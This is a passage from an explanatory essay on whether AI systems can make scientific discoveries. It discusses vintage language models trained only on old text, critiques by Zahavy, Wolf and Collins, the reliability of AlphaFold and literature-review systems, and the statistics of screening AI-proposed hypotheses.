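Small effects also make each experiment larger. Comparing treated and untreated groups by the usual statistical standards requires about 16σ²/d² measurements in each group, where d is the difference between the groups' averages and σ is the typical spread of individual measurements. That is about 64 measurements per group if the difference is half the spread, and 256 if it is a quarter.

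A negative laboratory result is also harder to interpret than a proof rejected by Lean, which identifies a step that fails. If a drug has no effect on cells in a dish, the hypothesis may be false, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been unhealthy. A model trained with such results as rewards would sometimes learn to avoid good ideas.

Choosing experiments well can save some of this time. Suppose a drug slows an enzyme, but it isn't known whether the drug competes with the molecule the enzyme acts on or attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. With typical constants and little of that molecule present, the first explanation predicts a reaction at 4.8% of its maximum speed and the second predicts 4.5%, a difference too small to detect with a noisy measurement. With a lot of the molecule present, the predictions are 98% and 50%, and one measurement may be enough to distinguish them.

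Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, built a system that looks for such experiments. It divides the work between a language model and ordinary statistical software:

1. The language model proposes equations that might describe the data.
2. The software fits the unknown constants in each equation and calculates Z, the probability that the equation gives to the data, averaged over plausible values of the constants. Each equation's weight is its Z divided by the total for all the equations.
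3. The software picks the experiment whose result should carry the most information about which equation is right and what its constants are.
4. The language model sees the new result, the weights and the places where the equations fit badly, and proposes new equations.

The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 in this system and in the alternatives they compared it with. On four sets of simulated problems, the system predicted new results more accurately than Claude did when predicting them directly. The system also recovered the exact equation more often than the alternatives. In three of the four sets, the researchers hid the names of the variables so that Claude could not recall a textbook law from the description. The system also based its predictions on equations that a scientist can read, unlike the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law.

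This suggests that a model can be more useful for proposing hypotheses than for replacing measurements, even when its direct predictions are poor. But a simulator returns every result at once, and its data always follow a fixed law. With ART, biologists still have to find out whether the enzyme does anything they can measure.

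## Tests with models trained only on old text

Current language models are trained on text about relativity and quantum theory, so deriving either one would prove little. To test whether a model can reach a new theory, researchers can train it only on text from before the theory existed, give it the evidence scientists had at the time, and see what it produces. Models trained this way are called vintage language models.

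### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the best-known version of this proposal in February 2026, when an interviewer asked what would convince him that a system had all the cognitive abilities of a person. According to the Indian Institute of Science's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), he suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that today's systems clearly couldn't and that one that could was still a few years away.

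The cutoff date affects what the test measures. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. Text up to 1911 should contain both, so the model in Hassabis's test could learn them from its training text. A model whose text stops at 1900 would also have to come up with these two ideas.

A more formal proposal from May 2026, the Einstein Test, adds rules against cheating. Developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee then chooses a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The testers describe the problem scientists faced, without stressing facts that look important only in hindsight. The system can ask for experimental results, and experts supply any that people of the period could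 have obtained. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. The proposal doesn't specify how much time the system gets or how many breakthroughs it has to reproduce.

### Light in separate pulses

Small vintage models are cheap to make. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training one with 340 million weights for about $80. It also lists several larger ones, including one whose training text stops at 1913.

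Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, hoping it would produce ideas from quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article about this and similar attempts.

One of the phenomena Hla described to the model was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Weak violet light can free electrons from potassium, while strong red light frees none. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency:

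highest energy of a freed electron = hf − W

Here f is the frequency, h is Planck's constant, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape, about 2.3 electronvolts for potassium. A packet of red light carries about 1.8 electronvolts, which is too little. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves the electron with up to 0.8 electronvolts. Making the light brighter adds more packets but doesn't change the energy of each one.

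Hla's model once generated the answer that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of packets, but the answer didn't develop the idea further. Most attempts failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without showing how the phenomena were related.

The remark about pulses is weaker evidence of invention than it seems. It doesn't explain why red light fails, since that requires the link between energy and frequency. It may also have come from the training text, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles and many later books discussed his theory.

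Hla also gave the model a thought experiment that had helped Einstein develop general relativity, in which someone in a closed lift can't tell whether the lift is at rest in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. This hint contained much of the equivalence principle, but the model still didn't reach the theory.

### Learning Python from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a larger vintage model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That text already covers relativity and quantum mechanics, but talkie could be tested on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. Levine and colleagues suggest such tests, but their first results come from two simpler tests.

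In the first, they measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They used bits per byte, which is the total loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes. A 100-byte description has a total loss of 100 bits at 1 bit per byte and 150 bits at 1.5 bits per byte. The extra 50 bits mean the model gave the exact wording a probability about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times smaller.

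Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is consistent with a model that knows little about later history, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model can predict. Descriptions of later events contain new names and words that would surprise even someone who had foreseen the events in outline.

The other test was whether a model that had read almost nothing about digital computers could learn to program one. The researchers put example Python functions in the prompt, then gave the model 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set. They tested models of several sizes and compared each with a model of the same design trained on web text.

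The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, though they slowly improved with more training computation. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. The most interesting was a decoder for a cipher that moves each letter five places through the alphabet. The prompt contained the encoder, and talkie copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus.

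Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since people in 1930 had written plenty about ciphers and about undoing addition by subtraction. But a model that only made small random changes to the example might also have produced the minus sign within 100 attempts. The result is still hard to explain by memory of similar programs, because the training text contained none. It is a small but clear case of in-context learning outside the range of that text.

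### Why failure proves little

The largest K2-Horizon model has more than 100 times as many weights as Hla's model. Its first stage of pretraining used roughly 700 times as many tokens as Hla's model was trained on, and about 60 times as many as Talkie was. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about current models, which can prove theorems that the original ChatGPT could not.

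The old text is also of poor quality, because it exists only on paper and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on this text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts.

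Developers also cannot freely use the later stages of training that made current models good at reasoning, because worked solutions written by a modern model could carry modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by first using material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Rewarding answers that a program can check might be safer, since checking the answer to an algebra problem gives the model no information about physics after 1911.

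Hassabis's test is also extremely hard. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so failing it doesn't distinguish a system that can't form theories from one as capable as an ordinary good physicist. Testing models on a series of discoveries of increasing difficulty would be more informative.

### Why success could mislead

A vintage model might also pass because later knowledge had leaked into its training text. Some documents have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. In a test about relativity, one such introduction to an old physics book could give away the answer. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but a 7-billion-weight version of talkie still produced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version produces some details of the Second World War, the United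 Nations and the division of Germany.

The prompt can give away part of the answer too. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 1,000 puzzling observations to choose from. Showing a model only the photoelectric effect gives it a hint, in Gowers's sense, of log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. The model doesn't have to recognise which observation matters, which may be the hardest part. The Einstein Test is meant to limit such hints, but the people who write the prompt know what physicists went on to discover.

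Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest also testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws. No text describes these worlds, so the strongest current models can be tested with no risk that they have already read the answers. If they found simple theories there but not in the real world, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the theories still to be found may be too complex or too hard to test. But a model could borrow an idea such as curved space from the real physics it has read about, so the test would measure how well it applies known concepts to new laws more than whether it can invent a concept.

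### No error to learn from

Some critics think larger vintage models would also fail, because forming a new theory takes something that prediction doesn't provide. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes this case from the history of general relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. He accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but argues that Einstein needed abduction.

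Zahavy argues that induction would not have been enough to reach general relativity, because almost no data contradicted Newton. The main exception was Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the sun in that time, so the error was less than one part in ten million, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. A system that only reduced its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. Deduction would not have been enough either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy says that Einstein reached his axioms by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a jump because they have no physical experience.

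Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it might also notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's universal time. It might even have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's law for weak gravity.

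What remains in dispute is mainly the equivalence principle, and text contains a strong clue to it. In Newton's theory, an object's inertial mass mᵢ determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object therefore accelerates at

a = (m_g / mᵢ) g

where g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses were equal to within about one part in a billion, which is why everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be equal. A system that searched physics books for unexplained coincidences could find this one without having felt itself fall. It would still have to guess that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, but nothing in Zahavy's argument shows that such a guess requires a body.

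Zahavy also says that the ARC puzzles test the logical part of the jump. Models have improved greatly at them since he wrote that. He thinks the puzzles leave out the imagined physical experience, and he proposes giving models simulated worlds they can act in. So the dispute is partly about what to add to a language model, rather than whether any AI could make the jump.

His argument also fits general relativity better than it fits some other scientific revolutions. Quantum theory, for example, began when Max Planck tried to explain precise measurements of the radiation from hot objects, so there was plenty of data to learn from.

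### Obedient students

In early 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his essay *The Einstein AI model* that models don't question what they have learned. Wolf was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but he found he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to invent anything that wasn't in a book. He thinks language models are similar, and calls them "yes-men on servers". Copernicus had to go against everything in his "training dataset" to propose that the earth goes around the sun, whereas most tests of AI ask difficult questions whose answers someone already knows.

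Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, puts a similar objection in terms of recombination. Special relativity required physicists to abandon their idea of time, whereas language models recombine what they were trained on. But the theory also kept a lot. Physicists already had the formula

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

which converts a time t at position x into the time t′ for an observer moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light. Zahavy recounts that Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be simply time. Dropping an assumption is not hard in itself. With a list of 20 assumptions, there are only 20 ways to drop one and 190 ways to drop two. It is much harder to notice an assumption that nobody has written down, or to know which of the resulting theories is worth years of work.

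The best evidence against Wolf is a model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a conjecture most experts had believed. The proof connected number theory with geometry, whereas Wolf wrote in 2025 that models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, one of the researchers behind the planetary-orbit experiment, considers the proof a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the model introduced small new abstractions rather than searching by brute force, although it drew on ideas already in the literature. Training on checkable rewards also weakens the comparison with an obedient student, because it can reinforce answers that nobody has written.

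Wolf anticipated part of this reply. Some people had cited move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, as evidence of Einstein-level intelligence. He answered that it was still a good student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go, and that the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing the game. The same distinction applies to the unit distance problem, because Erdős had already asked the question. Anyone working on a conjecture also knows that it may be false, whereas Copernicus questioned something that astronomers treated as settled. Models' reluctance to propose null hypotheses also suggests that they tend to go along with what the literature leads them to expect, so this part of Wolf's objection still has force.

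### New words and the people who use them

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the missing ingredient is membership of a scientific community. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, begins with BACON, a program from around 1980 that people credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. One of these laws says that

T² = a³

where T is the length of a planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the sun, with Earth's distance as 1. For Mars, T is 1.881 and a is 1.524, so both sides come to about 3.54. A program can find this pattern quickly in a table of clean values. Kepler had to extract it from imperfect observations, and to decide which differences were errors and which were real.

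Collins accepts that computers can outdo people when the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in chess, mathematics and much of molecular biology. Other science involves deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. Scientists settle these questions together and develop new language for problems nobody foresaw. In his view, a language belongs to the group that speaks it rather than to any one brain. A language model imitates the group's members by learning from what they have written, but it doesn't take part when the group works out what to say next.

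Inventing a language is probably not the main obstacle. Shalyt and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperating programs shifted from ordinary language towards codes of their own. Collins could reply that a private code is not a scientific concept until scientists use it. A practical test, then, might be whether researchers adopt a model's proposed concept because it helps their own work.

A model that suggests experiments, receives the results and discusses them with scientists participates in science more than one that only reads. If Collins is right, vintage models are especially likely to fail because the scientists they could have argued with are dead. Their failure would then be weak evidence about models that work with living researchers.

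### From equations back to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues, who include physicists at the Technion in Israel and at MIT, are concerned about the direction of AI in physics. They don't think AI lacks creativity, and they cite the unit distance proof and the counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable found in July 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem in mathematics.

Shalyt and colleagues divide the history of physics into three rough stages. In the first, ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. In the second, Kepler and others found equations that fitted the data. In the third, Newton, Einstein and others found principles from which such equations follow. AI has so far gone through the first two stages in reverse order. Early programs such as BACON searched for equations, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein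 shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without giving a law. Shalyt and colleagues found no case in which AI had introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

They attribute this trend to what people have chosen to build. Accurate predictions are useful immediately, and large networks are good at making them, so the trend doesn't show that AI can't form theories. It also has exceptions, since language models have recently helped find formulas for particle collisions. Some fields may have no simple law to find. The forces that fold a protein may be too interdependent for a short formula to describe, in which case a good predictor is the best anyone can hope for.

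New frameworks are also rare among human physicists. If they appeared at random about once every 20 years, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in any given two years. Language models have been capable of serious research for only a short time, so their failure to produce a new framework so far is weak evidence that they can't.

Shalyt and colleagues point out that generating new ideas is easy, but judging which ones are worth working out is much harder. Einstein stayed with relativity for years while most physicists saw no need for it. Scientists rarely write down how they make such choices, so training text contains few examples to learn from, and training on human preferences pulls a model towards the consensus.

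At the same event as Hassabis, Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, suggested that a model could learn this judgement the way graduate students do, by working as an apprentice to one outstanding scientist who constantly corrects it. Feedback from many people, he said, tends to average out whatever is distinctive. Hassabis thought models would also need to do experiments themselves.

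## When scientists need to know how an answer was reached

A scientist can reasonably rely on a result if someone has checked it, or if the method that produced it is reliable on cases of that kind. If a stranger guesses that 17 × 24 is 408, we can check the answer, and once we have, it doesn't matter that it was a guess. We seldom check a calculator's answer, because calculators reliably multiply numbers of that size. So how a model reached an answer matters most when nobody can check the answer, or when checking everything the model produces would take too much work.

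### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it makes extremely complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out but that seem to work. Biologists accept it because they can compare its predictions with experiments. In 2020, it did very well in a blind competition that used structures laboratories had measured but not yet published.

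Most of AlphaFold's predictions have never been checked individually, though. Walker writes in *The Death Of The Scientist* (2025) that AlphaFold learned from more than 150,000 measured structures and can predict more than 200 million. For nearly all of these, biologists rely on its track record and on the confidence score it gives each part of a prediction. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers value AlphaFold partly for these scores, which they use to decide when to turn to another method.

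They need such warnings because AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that more data can't eliminate such errors. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so no dataset can cover most of them. He thinks scientists should judge the whole workflow rather than the model alone, including the steps where they use existing knowledge of proteins to discard or qualify bad predictions. He adds that people can build such a workflow only where that knowledge is already mature. New fields are therefore the least likely to have one.

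Philosophers call this idea computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an algorithm picked out as a possible treatment for COVID-19. One could defend that choice by tracing it through the algorithm's data and operations. A reliabilist instead looks for evidence that the algorithm usually makes such choices correctly.

Deciding what counts as "such things" is difficult. Walker points out that AlphaFold works well for proteins made of the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth, but needs more data for the hundreds found in meteorites. Scientists can't tell from a record of success alone how far that success extends, but they often can if they know the method. For example, column addition works for numbers of any length, but narrow rules learned from three-digit numbers may fail on longer ones, even if both methods have been right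 every time so far.

### Right reasons, reliable procedures and usefulness

Mitchell cares about the method because people need "the right answer for the right reason" before they can trust a model, including in fields where no verifier exists. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify each success by explaining how they did it. He wants to build models that solve important problems.

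Bubeck's position is convincing for the unit distance proof, which mathematicians could check. It is much less convincing for an answer that nobody can check, because then we don't know whether the model has done anything useful. Linzen's standard is the most practical of the three, since researchers can test whether a model meets it by varying the problem. It also covers most of what Mitchell wants, because if a model carried out the right procedure on unfamiliar cases, scientists could trust its answers to them, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it reasoned.

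Scientists can also use a model without trusting it at all. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, separates finding an idea from justifying it, and gives an example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then worked out which three measurements affected its predictions most, used those to form a conjecture, and eventually proved a theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so people can trust the theorem without understanding the network.

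This defence works when it is practical for scientists to find a separate justification for each idea they take from the model, which depends on the task.

### Four research tasks

**A formal proof** is the easiest to trust. Once people have confirmed that the statement is the right one, Lean can check the proof, and its correctness doesn't depend on whether the model reasoned. Better reasoning only makes the model more likely to find a proof. A proof in ordinary language takes more work to check, because experts have to read it. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

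**A program with tests** is almost as easy to check, but the tests cover only the cases someone thought of. *ScienceIDE* (2026) cites SWE-bench Science, a set of 119 tasks from 98 software projects, which emphasises that tests can leave out part of what scientific code has to do. Suppose a program calculates the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide with the proportional formula instead of the logarithmic one. Its answer is only 0.5% too high for a 1% increase, so it would pass a test that allows an error of 1%, but it is 44% too high for a doubling. How the language model chose the formula matters for any input the tests miss, although a scientist can read the code and add more tests.

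A laboratory hypothesis may take weeks or months to test. The scientist can learn from the experiment whether it is true, without having to trust the model. But the scientist relies on the model's judgement when choosing which hypothesis is worth that time, and testing one hypothesis reveals little about those the model left out.

A study of AI answers about high-temperature superconductors shows how that judgement can fail. These materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, up to about −140 °C for copper-based ones called cuprates, and physicists still disagree about why. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), 12 experts wrote 67 questions about cuprates, and six AI systems from late 2024 answered them. Four of the systems could search the web, and two used a curated library of 1,726 experimental papers.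 Experts graded the answers as bad, OK or good without knowing which system had written them.

The systems did well when the answer was a definite number, such as the composition at which an electronic change occurs. They were worse at judging which evidence was still valid. When asked how electrons pair up in one class of cuprates, some cited early experiments without mentioning later ones that revised the conclusion, even though the library contained the later papers. A laboratory that based its next hypothesis on such an answer could spend months on an idea that the field had already dropped.

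**A literature review or a choice of problem** is the hardest to check, because the checker must already know the literature. For one question, about evidence that a phase transition at absolute zero explains the cuprates' behaviour, the experts expected ten kinds of evidence, but the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed a connection that the experts considered obvious because relevant papers in the library didn't use the term "quantum critical point". Checking a review's citations can reveal false statements, but not evidence the review left out.

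NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, scored best for balance, completeness and evidence. Venugopalan and Kim (2026) add in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* that the systems relying on the web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. All six systems are now old, and some of the experts noticed that newer ones handle text better, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. They are better evidence of how hard the answers are to check, since Guo and colleagues say that too few people can grade these answers for the method to scale to newer models.

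Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried an approach in the same field that took fewer resources. They had language models read nearly 18,000 highly cited papers and score each one's support for nine proposed explanations of superconductivity. The overall pattern of scores agreed with what physicists know about the field. On a sample of 50 papers, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts, and somewhat more when they used a different model. Stable scores aren't necessarily correct, since models that learned from similar text may share a mistake. Even a perfect summary of expert opinion doesn't show which opinion is wrong, and that is often what someone choosing a research problem most wants to know. If they ask a model, the answer's value depends almost entirely on how good the model's judgement is, which may take years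 to find out.

### Screening a thousand hypotheses

A model's reliability matters even when it only proposes ideas, though Duede's argument might suggest otherwise. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and uses a model to choose which to test. On familiar problems, the model selects 80% of the true hypotheses and 10% of the false ones. On unfamiliar problems, it still selects 80% of the true ones but also 30% of the false ones.

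| | Familiar ground | Unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 98 of 980 | 294 of 980 |
| Total to test | 114 | 310 |
| Share of these that are true | 14% | 5% |
| Tests for each true hypothesis | about 7 | about 19 |

Testing hypotheses at random would take 50 tests for each true one, so the model helps in both cases. But a laboratory that based its budget on the model's record on familiar problems would need nearly three times the money it expected.

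It might also take a long time to notice. If 14% of the accepted hypotheses are true, the chance that 30 tests in a row all fail is about 1%, so 30 failures would be a clear warning. But 30 two-week tests, run one after another, take more than a year. Even then, there might be no such warning, because if only 5% of the hypotheses are true, the first 30 tests would all fail only about 20% of the time.

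A rise in the acceptance rate is a faster sign. The model accepted 11% of all hypotheses on familiar ground and 31% on unfamiliar ground. With unchanged error rates, it would accept 31% only if about 30% of the hypotheses were true. A laboratory that knows that 30% is implausible can suspect the model before running any experiments.

### Hours saved and ideas waiting

Many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

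Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Automated laboratories could speed up experiments, but James Zou of Stanford told Hall that they can still run only a limited range, mostly in chemistry.

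These figures are scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog also isn't in itself evidence of progress. In the screening example, the list of 310 hypotheses contains the same number of true ones as the list of 114. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the study didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. That would be sensible if AI is more reliable on familiar topics, but it could leave fewer people working on unfamiliar questions.

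Scientists seem to give more attention to harder requests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The count leaves out any checks they made outside the chat.

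### Tests that a research group can run

Scientists can learn a lot about how reliable a model is on their own problems without looking inside the network. Chemists might, for example, want a model to predict which solvents will dissolve their new compounds.

Scientists can begin by rewording the problem, for example by giving a compound's structural formula instead of its name and adding an irrelevant detail. The prediction should stay the same. If it changes, the model is probably responding to the wording, as GPT-4 did when researchers renamed the parts of planning problems.

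Next, scientists can change the rules so that the right answer changes. For example, they might count a solvent as good only if it dissolves twice as much of the compound at 60 °C as at 20 °C. A model that keeps recommending the usual solvents has the same weakness as one that answers a riddle as if it still contained a trick that someone has removed.

They should also test the model, with web search switched off, on results published after its training text ends. The chemists' own unpublished measurements are even better, because a paper published after that date may have circulated earlier as a preprint. For example, in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), the researchers analysed their own dataset and asked 25 versions of language models to predict which factors would matter most in the results, without showing them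 the analysis or letting them browse. In mathematics, the First Proof challenge of February 2026 used ten unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia achieved the best result by solving six.

Altering the written steps is harder with commercial models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. The chemists can run the test on an open model or split the task themselves. To split it, they ask the model for an intermediate quantity, such as the compound's polarity, change the value, and give it to the model in a new conversation. If the recommended solvents don't change when they should, the model isn't using that quantity.

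Finally, the group needs to record every attempt, including the failures. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would still make thirty correct predictions in a row about 4% of the time. So a perfect record of that length makes an error rate above 10% unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is as low as 1%.

Small comparisons can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind reports that in Gary Peltz's tests of drugs against liver scarring, two of the AI co-scientist's three suggestions worked, but neither of Peltz's own two did. If the five drugs had been divided at random between the AI and Peltz, the two that worked would both have been among the AI's three 30% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system chooses better than Peltz.

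### Whether people need to understand the result

A model could pass all these tests and still leave scientists without an explanation. Jeannot compares this to chess, where even grandmasters can't always say why an engine chooses a move but trust the engine because it wins. He fears that science could end up with theories that predict accurately but that nobody understands. That would make it harder to spot errors in a theory, extend it by analogy to another field, or tell where it stops working.

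Understanding how a model reaches its answers can show scientists what they need to measure better. When the British government responded to COVID-19 in 2020, it relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) describes how Peter Coveney's team tested CovidSim by varying 60 of its inputs. Three of them accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case isolates. Unlike most individual weights in a neural network, each of these inputs stands for something in the world, so epidemiologists could see which assumptions mattered most and try to measure them better.

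But scientists often understand their own models less completely than this contrast suggests. CovidSim had 940 inputs, and its lead developer didn't know the number until Coveney told him. Coveney and Wouter Edeling have developed a way to estimate how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions. This could give networks something like error bars, but nobody has yet shown that the method can detect hallucinations.

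Explaining the network wouldn't necessarily explain the phenomenon either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that we may not know what causes a phenomenon even when a model predicts it reliably and we have an accurate account of what the model computes. For example, an accurate account of the network that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses would describe the ellipses but would not include gravity.

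Whether this is a problem depends on what the scientist wants. A chemist designing a drug may need only a protein's shape, which a correct prediction supplies. A biologist who wants to know how the protein folds gets much less from AlphaFold because, as Walker points out, it doesn't explain the physics or the path of folding. That biologist is looking for the explanation itself and can use a prediction at most to test it.

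The explanation doesn't have to come from the model that found the result. Mathematicians simplified the unit distance proof themselves, though simplifying a proof of 17 million lines is much harder. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind can imagine a future in which machines make the discoveries and mathematicians are left to understand them and decide which questions to pursue.
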